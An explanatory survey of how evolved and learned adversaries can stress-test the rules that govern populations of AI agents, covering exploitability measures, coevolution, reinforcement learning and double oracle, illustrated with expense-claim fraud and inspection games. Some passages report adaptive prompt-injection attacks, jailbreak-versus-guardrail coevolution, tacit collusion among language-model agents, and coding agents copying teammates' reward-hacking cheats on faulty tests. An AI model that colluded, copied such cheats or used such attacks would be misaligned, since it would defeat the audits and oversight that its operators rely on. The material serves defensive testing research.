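# Evolved and learned adversaries as stress tests for the rules governing AI agent populations

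## Rules, agent populations and adversaries

AI agents are programs, many of them built on language models, that act on someone's behalf. They buy and sell, write code, post messages and commission work from other agents. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes large populations of agents that find one another through open registries and pay one another through shared protocols, with no central operator giving orders. Such populations need rules about who wins a sale, whose reputation counts and whose work an auditor checks. One way to test those rules before using them is to build a simulation, add an opponent that searches for ways to profit from the rules, and study what it finds. The method borrows from economics, computer security and research on game-playing programs.

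Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids and the outcome is a sale at some price. In a rating system, the messages are reviews and the outcome is a ranking. Under an audit schedule, the messages are claims or tax returns and the outcome is a list of the ones to inspect.

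A mechanism can fail to produce the outcome its designer wanted even when everyone follows its rules. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each knows only what the piano is worth to them. They name prices at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, the piano would be sold exactly when Peter values it more. But Erika does better by asking slightly more than her true value, because she risks only sales that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a higher price on the rest. Peter bids below his true value for the same reason. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium with simple (linear) bidding they trade only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by more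 than 1/4, and seven in sixteen of the worthwhile sales never happen.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if participants do best by reporting truthfully. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no incentive-compatible mechanism with voluntary participation can complete every worthwhile sale between such a buyer and seller. Proofs like theirs are the strongest evidence about a rule, but they are hard to obtain when many agents interact repeatedly and learn. Researchers then use agent-based models. *Agent-Based Modeling* (Bonabeau, 2002) defines such a model as a collection of autonomous decision-makers, each of which assesses its own situation and acts on a set of rules. The modeller specifies the individuals, runs the simulation and observes what they produce together.

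Bonabeau also describes an early use of such a model to look for loopholes. In 1997 the NASDAQ stock market was about to reduce its tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move, from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth and eventually to a cent. The company Bios Group built a model in which simulated investors and market makers traded under different rules. Some of the strategies came from neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), because the regulators particularly wanted to see strategies no real trader had discovered yet. The model also suggested that smaller ticks could widen the gap between buying and selling prices, the opposite of what market professionals expected.

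An adversary is an agent, or a population of agents, optimised to profit from a mechanism or to damage it. It looks for exploits, which are strategies that the rules permit or fail to catch and that gain their user something the designer did not intend. The Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) uses the word "hack" more narrowly, for a strategy that follows the rules but subverts their purpose, which excludes plain cheating. When a 2017 US law capped the deduction for property taxes, for instance, some taxpayers tried to pay their 2018 bills early. The broader meaning is better suited to testing mechanisms, because a false claim that no auditor examines does as much damage as a legal trick. Some faults are not exploits in either sense. The same law contained a typing error that taxed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000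 or more. Nobody could profit from the error, so a search for profit would not have found it.

### Scripted attackers and attackers that search

Suppose a company lets software agents file expense claims, and its rule sends every claim above 100 to an auditor, who recognises every false claim and refuses to pay it. To test the rule, an engineer simulates a thousand dishonest agents, each programmed to file one false claim of 150. The auditor catches all thousand. These agents are scripted attackers, which means that the engineer wrote their behaviour in advance and they do not get better at beating the rule.

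The engineer then tests the rule against an adversary that can split a claim in two. It can repeatedly file two false claims of 75 and collect 150, because neither claim reaches the auditor. The perfect score from the first test was accurate, but it only measured the rule against one strategy, which a persistent cheat would soon abandon.

Security researchers have measured the same gap in language models. In tests of defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against attackers that watched the results and revised their wording. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, made the same comparison in bargaining, auctions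 and trade. They replaced hand-written attacks with an opponent that kept whatever raised its own profit, and agents that had looked strong against fixed opponents became consistently exploitable. The method is useful for testing economic rules because nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as an attack. Hard bargaining, bluffing and outright deception are all judged by the profit they bring.

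### Measuring exploitability

The general measure is a subtraction. Let *S* be the set of strategies open to the adversary, *u(s)* the average payoff of a strategy *s* under the mechanism, and *h* honest play. Then:

exploitability = (the largest *u(s)* for any *s* in *S*) − *u(h)*

The strategy that reaches the maximum is the adversary's best response. In the expense example, honest play earns 0 because a true claim only repays money the agent has already spent. The result depends heavily on what *S* contains.

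| What the adversary may file | A best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| One false claim of 150, or nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| One claim of any size | One claim of 100 | 100 |
| A claim of 150, split in two | 75 and 75 | 150 |
| Two claims of any size | 100 and 100 | 200 |
| Any number of claims | None: one more claim always pays | Unlimited |

The rule audits claims above 100, so a claim of exactly 100 passes. If an adversary could file two claims of any size and its search stopped at 75 for each, it would find a gain of 150 when 200 was possible.

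The measure comes from game research. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) deals with two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, where the benchmark is the payoff that perfect play guarantees. Most mechanisms have no such benchmark, so honest play, the behaviour the designer intended, is used instead. In games, if one side's behaviour does not change, finding the best response to it becomes an ordinary learning problem for a single agent. The same is true of mechanisms, so a tester can freeze the mechanism and train an adversary against it. However, finding the exact best response requires visiting every possible decision point, and full no-limit Texas hold'em poker has roughly 10^160 of those. For anything large, the tester has to settle for the best strategy that a limited search finds.

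Apart from noise due to averaging over a finite number of runs, such a search can't overstate the maximum but may fall well short of it, so its result is a lower bound. Timbers and colleagues tested two search methods on a simplified version of two-player no-limit poker, against deliberately bad players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Their own method combined a search through possible moves with a trained neural network. The older method, local best response, looked a short way ahead and relied on a hand-written poker rule of thumb. Against a player that always calls, the true exploitability was 2.33 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per game; the older method found 2.31 and the newer one only 1.61. Against a player that moves at random, the true exploitability was 8.80; the newer method found 8.71 and the older one only 5.69. Each method missed about a third of the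 possible gain in one case where the other found almost all of it, and a tester using only one of them would have had no way of knowing.

A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of its target. When Timbers and colleagues trained their adversary against a chess program, the adversary learned to beat an early version but not versions with at least twice as much training. They attribute this to a lack of signal, because the adversary never won a game by accident that it could learn from. Yet even the fully trained program could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above its level 5 setting, so the adversary's failure is hard to read as proof of robustness.

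Finding an exploit is stronger evidence than finding none, which shows only that one search, with one budget, failed. A tester can replay an exploit to prove that the simulated system has a weakness, though the weakness may belong to the simulator. For example, one adversary beat a Go program by prolonging games until the computer's scoring counted stones that human players would have removed as dead.

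Several searches for an adversary are better than one. For a system of many interacting agents, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes training three adversaries separately, each by a different method, and reporting the highest gain among them. That figure is still only a lower bound on what an adversary could gain, and the paper labels it "estimated exploitability". A fall in the estimate over time also calls for caution. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), adversaries trained against a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker earned about 1.0 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The program most likely improved, but a search that failed to find the weaknesses of a more complicated opponent would produce a similar decline.

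### What the tester must decide in advance

The test's result depends on what the adversary may do, so the tester has to set assumptions about this before the search begins. Security engineers call these assumptions a threat model. In a test of rules, the threat model covers the adversary's allowed actions, information, budget, number of identities and goal.

The actions are the set *S* in the formula. In theory, a larger set cannot lower exploitability, since every old strategy remains available. But Timbers and colleagues note that local best response sometimes found less exploitability when it had more bet sizes to choose from, presumably because the extra options made the good ones harder to find. A tester who widens the adversary's options may need to widen the search as well.

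What the adversary knows matters just as much. Timbers and colleagues gave their poker adversary its opponent's complete strategy but not the opponent's cards, because a player who could see the cards would be solving a different and easier problem. In the expense example, an adversary that knows the threshold of 100 can split its claim at once, while one that doesn't has to probe, perhaps by filing 150, losing it, and trying 75. Keeping the threshold secret makes the rule look stronger in the test, but the advantage lasts only until somebody publishes the threshold or works it out.

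Probing uses up the search budget. If the uninformed adversary has only one attempt, it files its 150, loses it, and the test gives an exploitability of zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that building a robust defence often looks "deceptively easy" against fixed attackers or those with little computing power. In the search that Wang and colleagues used, the budget consisted of the number of rounds, new variants per round, games used to score each variant, and survivors. Setting these numbers beforehand and publishing them with the result keeps a tester from stopping as soon as the result looks good.

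The number of identities an adversary controls can determine the outcome by itself. Suppose the company repairs its rule by adding up each account's claims and auditing any account whose total passes 100. An adversary with one account can now take at most 100 without an audit, however it divides the money. With ten accounts it can take 1,000. Accounts that look independent but are controlled by one party are known as Sybil identities, and a per-account rule limits an adversary only to the extent that opening more accounts is difficult.

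The payoff also depends on the adversary's goal. An adversary that seeks profit keeps profitable strategies. One that seeks damage might file a thousand genuine claims of 101 just to overload the auditor. That strategy would earn nothing, so a test that scored only profit would discard it. For this kind of adversary, the payoff in the formula has to be the harm done to the system.

### Why populations need tests of their own

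*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. All three require more than one agent, so testing a single agent will not reveal them.

Agents also copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems that included one faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and forbade them to cheat to pass it. Working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% did. Agents still copied cheats that had been caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one that the record almost always labelled as rejected. Models differed a good deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. None of these agents was an optimised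 adversary, which makes the result more worrying for a designer of audit rules. An agent that discovers it can split an expense claim may cost the company only 150, but the loss passes 150,000 if a thousand others can read its record and do the same.

Collusion is harder to detect from outside, because each agent's behavior may look normal. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites market experiments in which language-model agents tacitly colluded and divided the market without being told to. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) says that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone may form them inside a communication network, though it presents this as a risk, not a measured result. Proofs about mechanisms may not rule out collusion either, because a guarantee that no single participant can gain by misreporting does not cover a group that misreports together.

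A group of that kind may involve only one person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one party could present many agents as independent decision-makers to evade both reputation systems and competition rules. Agent accounts are already easy to create. *Hacking Moltbook*, a review of a social network for AI agents by the security company Wiz, reports that about 17,000 people owned the network's 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 each, and that anyone could have registered millions more with a simple loop. A test that allows the adversary only one account imposes a limit that a platform like that does not enforce.

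## Coevolution of attackers and rules

A tester who holds the rules fixed and searches for an attacker's best response learns how one version of the rules fails, and has to search again whenever the designer changes them. Coevolution automates both the search and the redesign. A population of attackers and a population of rules evolve together, and each candidate's score depends on how well it does against the other population. Researchers have applied the method to network attacks and defences and, in one case, to tax schemes and audit sheets.

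The idea dates from 1990, when Danny Hillis was using simulated evolution to design sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, recounts that the first networks stagnated and overfitted their test lists. Hillis then let the test lists evolve too, rewarding lists that a network failed to sort, and the networks improved notably, although Casas complains that Hillis published few measurements. Later in the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed fitness sharing, shared sampling and the hall of fame as techniques for keeping this kind of coevolution productive.

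### The algorithm step by step

Attacks and defences must first be written in a form that random changes can alter without producing nonsense. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, do this with a grammar, a set of rules for building valid sentences. Each candidate is a list of whole numbers, and a program reads the numbers in turn to choose among the grammar's options until it has a complete attack or defence. For expense claims, the attackers' grammar might define an attack as one or more claims, each with an amount and an account. The defenders' grammar might offer thresholds and a choice of what to add up. An attack that the attackers' grammar cannot express will never evolve, so that grammar also defines the threat model, in a form that an expert can read and dispute.

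Next the two populations play each other. Suppose three attackers meet three audit rules in the expense example. The attackers' gains form a cross-play matrix:

| Attacker | Audit claims above 100 | Audit accounts totalling above 100 | Audit everything | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim of 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two claims of 75, one account | 150 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Two claims of 75, two accounts | 150 | 150 | 0 | 100 |
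| **Rule's average loss** | 100 | 50 | 0 | |

Each attacker's score comes from its row and each rule's score from its column, either as an average or by another summary such as the worst result. Judged by their worst result, the first two rules tie at 150, and this is the better measure for a rule that will face a determined cheat. Scoring candidates against many opponents keeps one from surviving just because it drew an easy opponent, but a full matrix with *N* candidates on each side takes *N*² matches. Pairing every candidate once takes only *N* matches, but makes the scores depend heavily on the draw.

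The program then copies high-scoring candidates more often than low-scoring ones, changes a few numbers in the copies (mutation) and combines parts of two parents (crossover). The offspring replace weaker candidates, and the matches begin again. In this example, the attacker with two accounts would leave the most descendants, and some of them would probably open a third account.

The two sides can take these steps together or in turn. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the simultaneous version as a pair of updates, in which *A* stands for the attackers, *D* for the defences (here the rules), *t* for the generation and *U* for one round of selection and variation:

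*A*(t+1) = *U*[*A*(t), given *D*(t)]

*D*(t+1) = *U*[*D*(t), given *A*(t)]

When both sides evolve simultaneously, each responds to the other's current generation. In the alternating version, one side is held fixed for a set number of generations while the other evolves, then they swap. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, prefer alternation because it avoids replaying old matches and makes the opposition change more slowly. They cite experiments in which agents did better when their environment changed every few generations than when it changed every generation. However, alternation adds a setting to tune, the length of each turn.

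In the table, auditing everything gets a perfect score, but no company would want that rule because the auditor would also have to read every honest claim. A designer could subtract the cost of audits from the score, but would then have to decide beforehand how much fraud one audit is worth. The alternative is to treat losses and audits as separate objectives. Suppose the three rules send the auditor 5, 20 and 100 out of every hundred honest claims. None of them beats another on both losses and audits, so all three belong to the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A rule that lost 100 on average and audited 30 out of every hundred honest claims would drop out, because the account rule does better on both. The algorithm evolves the whole front, and a person then chooses a rule from it.

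### The two-site inspection game

A small game shows why this process may never settle. An inspector can check one of two sites, worth 3 and 1. An attacker strikes one site and gains its value only if the inspector is at the other. Each side in turn makes its best reply to the other's last move.

| Who moves | Inspector checks | Attacker strikes | Attacker's gain | Most an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
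| Start | Site worth 3 | Site worth 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker | Site worth 3 | Site worth 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inspector | Site worth 1 | Site worth 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker | Site worth 1 | Site worth 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inspector | Site worth 3 | Site worth 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the same as the first, so the sequence repeats. Letting both sides move simultaneously does not break the cycle, because in every row exactly one side has a reason to change. Each move improves the mover's score, but it can also make the mover's rule worse. When the inspector correctly responds to the latest attack by leaving the larger site, its loss falls from 1 to 0, but the exploitability of its rule rises from 1 to 3. A graph of the scores would look like an arms race and would not show this. The best fixed rule is to stay at the larger site and lose 1, and an inspector can improve on that only by choosing between sites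 at random in the right proportions.

Simione and Nolfi describe the same four-step cycle in pairs of competing populations, and cite biologists who found cycling in a species of lizard. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) also report cycling in rock-paper-scissors experiments. They measured how far the players' mixture of moves was from the balanced one, using a standard distance between probability distributions. Under ordinary evolution, the distance rose slightly, from about 0.079 to 0.088.

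### How coevolution fails, and the remedies

Cycling arises when superiority is intransitive, as when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Forgetting, which is closely related, occurs when a population loses its ability to beat an opponent that has disappeared, because current matches no longer reward that ability. For example, the inspector abandons the larger site as soon as nobody is attacking it.

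Rosin and Belew's hall of fame addresses both problems by saving the best member of every generation and testing later candidates against the saved members too. In the inspection game, if the archive holds equal numbers of attacks on each site, checking the larger site loses 0.5 on average and checking the smaller one loses 1.5, so the inspector keeps checking the larger site. That remains the better choice as long as more than a quarter of the archived attacks are on the larger site.

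As the archive grows, a candidate gains more from beating old opponents than from answering new ones, and selection becomes tailored to the history of a single run. Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*. They point to an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in which robots evolved with a hall of fame beat their own ancestors more reliably than robots evolved without one did, but did worse in matches between the two groups. A Pareto archive grows more slowly because it stores only distinct opponents that no other stored opponent dominates. Shi and colleagues instead score each candidate against a sample of current rivals and one long-standing opponent, which they replace only under strict conditions. In three-move rock-paper-scissors, this reduced the distance from balance to 0.0005. With a thousand moves, the distance was 0.0108, barely better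 than the 0.0114 from ordinary evolution.

Archives also work for language models. *DACE* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other and mixes past attacks into the defender's training. Attacks from earlier rounds succeeded against later defenders at most 1.88% of the time.

Disengagement happens when one side gets so far ahead that every member of the other side scores the same, which leaves selection no basis for choosing among them. Timbers and colleagues' chess adversary had much the same problem because it never won a game it could learn from. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, demonstrate disengagement in a game where each player is a string of 100 ones and zeros and the string with more ones wins. Both populations climbed to 100 ones when mutation favoured neither side. When mutation favoured ones in one population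 and zeros in the other, both reached about 50 by generation 150, and then the favoured side got so far ahead that every match had the same result. Selection became random, and the populations drifted to about 75 and 25 ones, where mutation alone would have taken them.

One family of remedies stops rewarding candidates for winning too many matches. If *x* is the share of matches a candidate wins, reduced virulence gives it a fitness of 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*². This peaks at *x* = *v*, so when *v* is 0.5 the fittest attacker is one that wins half its matches. A later version adjusts *v* automatically. Substitution of the fittest, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's method, needs no such setting. Whenever the gap δ between the two populations' average scores has widened, it replaces *n*δ^(1/δ) of the *n* members of each population. Copies of the best members replace the worst in the trailing population,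 and copies of the worst replace the best in the leading one. A gap of 0.5 leads to the replacement of a quarter of each population, and a gap of 0.3 less than 2%.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge ran both methods 50 times at each of 50 combinations of mutation bias. Substitution kept the populations engaged in every run at 38 combinations, compared with 12 for the self-adjusting version of reduced virulence. But the two methods found the best possible string about equally often, so staying engaged did not by itself produce better solutions. Substitution also removes outliers abruptly, so a tester using it should save the strongest attackers before it overwrites them.

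Miconi and Channon found a simpler fix for contests with graded results. They test two members of the same population against the same opponent and keep whichever does better, even if both lose. Mechanisms that pay or fine agents often produce graded results, since an attacker fined 10 has done better than one fined 50. The fix fails if every attacker ends with the same amount, as happens when the rule is to audit everything.

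A candidate overspecialises when it becomes very good against some opponents at the expense of others. This is more likely when the contest involves several distinct skills, or when each candidate meets only a few rivals. Fitness sharing counters it by splitting the credit for each defeated opponent among all the candidates that defeated it. If ten rules each stop the same nine attacks, they earn a tenth of a point per attack, or 0.9 each. An eleventh rule that stops only one attack, but one that no other rule stops, earns a full point and survives. Shared sampling chooses test opponents on a similar principle. It starts with the opponent that won most often in the last generation, then adds others that beat the candidates the first one lost to, so that a small sample covers more weaknesses.

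In 2001, Jason Noble and Richard Watson treated each opponent as a separate objective. A poker player stayed on their Pareto front unless some other player did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Casas reports that this beat an ordinary genetic algorithm, though without remarkable results. The number of objectives grows with the number of opponents, and Simione and Nolfi object that it often becomes too large for a practical search.

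A mediocre stable state is harder to notice, because the populations keep competing. They cycle through a few strategies, and neither finds new ones. In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) tried to prevent this by rewarding simulated predators and prey for behaving differently from present and past members of their own population. They ran each method 30 times. With ordinary scoring, 23 of the 30 runs typically settled on one kind of predator, which drove around at full speed until it saw the prey, then chased it. Rewarding novelty produced much more variety, including predators that waited by a wall, but did not significantly improve the best scores.

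Variety may matter more for testing a mechanism, because each distinct exploit may need its own patch. Two kinds of predator were about as effective as the usual ones, but only one of the 30 ordinary runs explored them. A tester who ran the search only once would very likely have missed both.

### Progress against unfamiliar opponents

A rule's score can rise because its attackers got worse, so rising scores alone don't show that coevolution is making progress. Researchers therefore distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against earlier opponents) and global progress (against all possible opponents). They can only estimate global progress, usually by testing against opponents from other runs. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) tracks progress with a dominance tournament, which keeps a list of advances and adds a new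 champion only if it beats every strategy already on the list. In the paper's robot duels, each comparison took 288 games.

Simione and Nolfi tested for global progress with simulated robots, 80 predators and 80 prey, over 150,000 generations. In plain coevolution, every robot evolved against all the current opponents. In their "generalist" method, ten robots evolved for 100 generations against ten varied opponents, and the program then compared them with the original 80 robots against all 80 opponents. This step discarded robots that had improved only against the ten they trained with. The researchers ran each version five times and tested earlier robots against opponents from the last generation. Plain coevolution produced no sustained improvement, but with the generalist method, predators improved significantly until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000. The generalist robots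 also did better against robots from the plain runs than against other generalist robots.

Archives did better in a larger comparison. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) ran four methods ten times each, with 75 billion simulation steps per run. They played the best predators and prey from all 40 runs against one another. A predator's score is the share of the time limit left when it catches its prey, and the prey's score is one minus the predator's score.

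| Method | Predators' average | Prey's average |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive that discards dominated opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Ten populations sharing one archive | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods made progress over the whole run, but only the generalist method improved in every phase, while the others sometimes got worse. The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. Both experiments used the same pursuit game and came from the laboratory that devised the winning method, so it is unclear how well the ranking would hold for audit rules or auctions.

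The champions had weaknesses too. One generalist predator, effective against most prey, spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. A strategy can therefore do well on average against many opponents and still be seriously exploitable, so a tester who coevolves a rule should freeze it afterwards and search for the attack that works best against it.

Language-model versions of the method show similar gains. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 100 starting tasks kept out of training. The attacker's success rate against the original defender rose from 55.81% before coevolution to 92.59% after it. The final attacker succeeded only 49.82% of the time against the final defender, but this means the hardened agent still failed in about half the cases against an attacker from its own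 training. *CoDeL* (2026) used a more independent test, in which a coevolved defence against prompt injection faced, without retraining, new attack programs that adapted to each defence. One of them succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against the strongest rival defence. *Peer Pressure* (2026) coevolves models that hide security flaws in code with models that look for them. It also measures its detectors against an outside attacker and past opponents, because neither becomes easier to beat when the attacker in training stops improving.

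Candidates from different generations are scored against different opponents, so even a run that makes progress has no obvious winner. O'Reilly and colleagues store the candidates and, once evolution has finished, replay selected attacks against selected defences. They then rank the candidates again, partly by their results against opponents from outside the run. In their example, a combined score and a worst-case score ranked different attackers first. The designer has to choose between the scores by deciding whether the rule needs to do well overall or to avoid disaster.

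### Attackers and defenders across the agentic web

Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose using coevolution to protect agents that meet strangers on the open internet. One population would consist of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into forbidden behaviour, and the other of guardrails that block them. Every jailbreak would be tested against every guardrail, and the two sides would evolve in turn. Each side would keep a Pareto front of its best trade-offs, with attackers balancing success against the risk of detection and defenders balancing safety against refusing legitimate requests. The position paper reports no experiments and draws its support from wargame simulations, where Deb and others have used the same procedure to evolve attack and defence strategies.

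Raj and Deb would also measure the pressure on each side by comparing what it achieves against a cooperative opponent with what it achieves once both sides have adapted. For a guardrail, this would measure how much an attacker harms honest users by causing needless refusals. A similar measure for an audit rule could cover the honest claims it delays.

The main obstacle is the expense of the cross-play matrix, in which every attacker plays every defender. In a wargame each match is a quick calculation, but here it takes at least one call to a language model. With 100 attackers and 100 defenders, a generation takes 10,000 matches, and 200 generations take two million. At one call per match and one cent per call, a run costs $20,000. If each match is a negotiation that takes twenty calls, a run costs $400,000. The experiments on robots suggest that a tester would want several runs.

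Raj and Deb suggest two ways to save money. The first is to have each candidate play only a sample of its opponents, as Shi and colleagues do. Sampling a tenth of them cuts the cost to a tenth, but a rule that only one attacker in a hundred can break will then not face that attacker in nine generations out of ten. The second is to use a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts the result of a match without playing it. Surrogates make mistakes, so the most recent version of the wargame procedure dropped them. This was affordable only because its matches cost so little.

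Raj and Deb leave open whether taking turns would still work on a network where thousands of separately run attackers and defenders change on their own schedules, and what happens when several attackers cooperate. They warn that evolving strong defences also produces strong attacks, and recommend restricting access to the evolved attackers and publishing only how well the defenders resist attack.

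## Reinforcement learning and population-based training

Coevolution finds attackers by changing them at random and keeping the ones that do better. Reinforcement learning trains one attacker at a time, adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards its actions bring. It suits long interactions, where an action may bring no reward itself but allow a later action to bring one. A tester can use it to attack a finished rule, and researchers also train whole populations of these learners against one another.

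### Training against a frozen target

The tester holds the rule fixed and decides what the adversary observes, what it may do and what earns it a reward. The same setup applies to auctions, negotiations and simulated regulations. For example, an adversary with two accounts could test the expense rule that audits any account whose claims total more than 100. At each step, the adversary observes how much it has claimed from each account. It can file a false claim of any size or switch accounts, and its reward is the money the company pays out.

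At first the adversary acts at random. It keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, and after every step it moves that estimate towards:

reward + γ × (the highest estimate in the next situation)

The discount γ is a number below 1, say 0.9, that makes later money count for less. Switching away from a full account pays nothing, but it leads to a fresh account on which a claim of 100 will succeed, so the estimate for switching rises to 0.9 × 100, or 90. The estimate for filing the first claim of 100 then rises to 100 + 0.9 × 90, or 181. The adversary has learned to value a second account without being told about the trick.

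This method, Q-learning, approximates a best response because the adversary gradually explores less and more often takes the action with the highest estimated value. In a problem this small, it will find the best response. In a larger one, a neural network has to estimate the value of situations that did not occur in training, and the result is again only a lower bound on exploitability. The target must stay frozen throughout training, because the estimates are reliable only if the same action keeps having the same consequences.

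In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this set-up to sabotage teams of three to ten cooperating agents, each controlling one unit in battles in the video game StarCraft II. The attacker observes the whole battlefield and the number of attacks it has left. At each step it picks at most one agent and forces it to take the action that the agent itself rates lowest. The attacker's reward is the negative of the team's reward.

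An attacker with a limited number of attacks tends to use them all at the start. To discourage this, Yuan and colleagues subtract from its reward a penalty that grows as its choices depart from a reference pattern that attacks in only 5% of steps. Their attacker also has more information than usual because it can read its victims' estimates. The test therefore measures the damage an insider could do, and an outsider would probably do less.

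### What self-play misses

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. The program therefore gets no practice against moves its copies avoid. A strategy that loses to most opponents soon disappears from self-play, even if it would beat this particular program. An exploiter can still learn such a strategy because it is rewarded only for beating a fixed version of the target program. Adversaries trained this way have beaten Go programs far stronger than themselves.

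Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured a related weakness in pairs of agents that learned side by side. In their game of laser tag, each agent saw only part of the map and scored by hitting the other with a beam of light. The researchers trained several pairs, changing only the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and then swapped partners between pairs. On one small map, agents that had trained together earned 30.44 points between them, while agents from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, the loss was 71.7%. The loss nearly vanished in two other games, presumably because agents in those games had little need to react to each other.

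A simulated market could mislead a tester in the same way. If its agents all learned together, they may look stable only because they have adapted to one another's habits. The tester can easily check for this by swapping in agents from another run.

### Double oracle and the solution of the inspection game

In the two-site inspection game, the inspector and the attacker went round in circles because each replied only to the other's latest move. The double oracle algorithm keeps every earlier strategy and replies to a mixture of them. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. The algorithm has four steps:

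1. Give each side a small set of strategies.
2. Work out the payoff for every pairing and solve this restricted game. The solution is a mixture of strategies for each side that it cannot improve on using only its own set.
3. For each side, search all possible strategies for the best response to the other side's mixture.
4. If neither response earns more than the current mixture, stop. Otherwise, add the new responses to the sets and return to step 2.

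If both sides begin with only the site worth 3, the inspection game takes three rounds:

| Round | Inspector's set | Attacker's set | Solution | Attacker's gain | Strategy to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site worth 3 | Site worth 3 | Both choose the site worth 3 | 0 | Attacker: site worth 1 |
| 2 | Site worth 3 | Both sites | Attacker strikes the site worth 1 | 1 | Inspector: site worth 1 |
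| 3 | Both sites | Both sites | Each side mixes | 3/4 | None |

To derive the proportions in the last row, let *p* be the probability that the inspector checks the site worth 3. Striking that site earns the attacker 3(1 − *p*) on average, and striking the other earns *p*. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the inspector does best to make them equal, which gives *p* = 3/4.

Let *q* be the probability that the attacker strikes the site worth 3. The inspector loses 1 − *q* on average by checking that site and 3*q* by checking the other. These losses are equal when *q* = 1/4. So the inspector checks the valuable site three times in four, the attacker strikes it one time in four, and the attacker's expected gain is 3/4.

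Randomising reduces the inspector's loss from 1, under the best fixed rule, to 3/4. The inspector also no longer needs to keep the rule secret, because an attacker who knows the proportions still gains 3/4 at either site. The inspector has to hide only where it will go next.

In a finite two-player game, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium, but it may have to list every strategy first, as it did here. Listing every strategy is infeasible when strategies are neural networks. Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles, which replace the exact best response with a trained one. A policy is a complete way of behaving, such as a trained network. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random. The algorithm then holds the opponents' mixture fixed, draws an opponent from it for each practice game and trains a new policy by reinforcement learning. It adds the new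 policy to the player's set, simulates the pairings that have not yet been played and computes a new mixture.

Several older methods differ from this one only in the mixture of opponents they train against. Training against only the latest opponent produces the cycle in the inspection game. Fictitious play gives all earlier opponents equal weight, which resembles training against a hall of fame. Double oracle uses the equilibrium of the restricted game as its mixture.

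Because of this approximation, the learner can miss a profitable response, and the algorithm may then stop too early with a mixture that is still exploitable. The payoff table also grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five, and filling each entry takes simulated games. Markets with many traders, or games in which one side's gain is not the other's loss, can have several equilibria. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses may overfit to one of them, so their method keeps some weight on every policy in the set.

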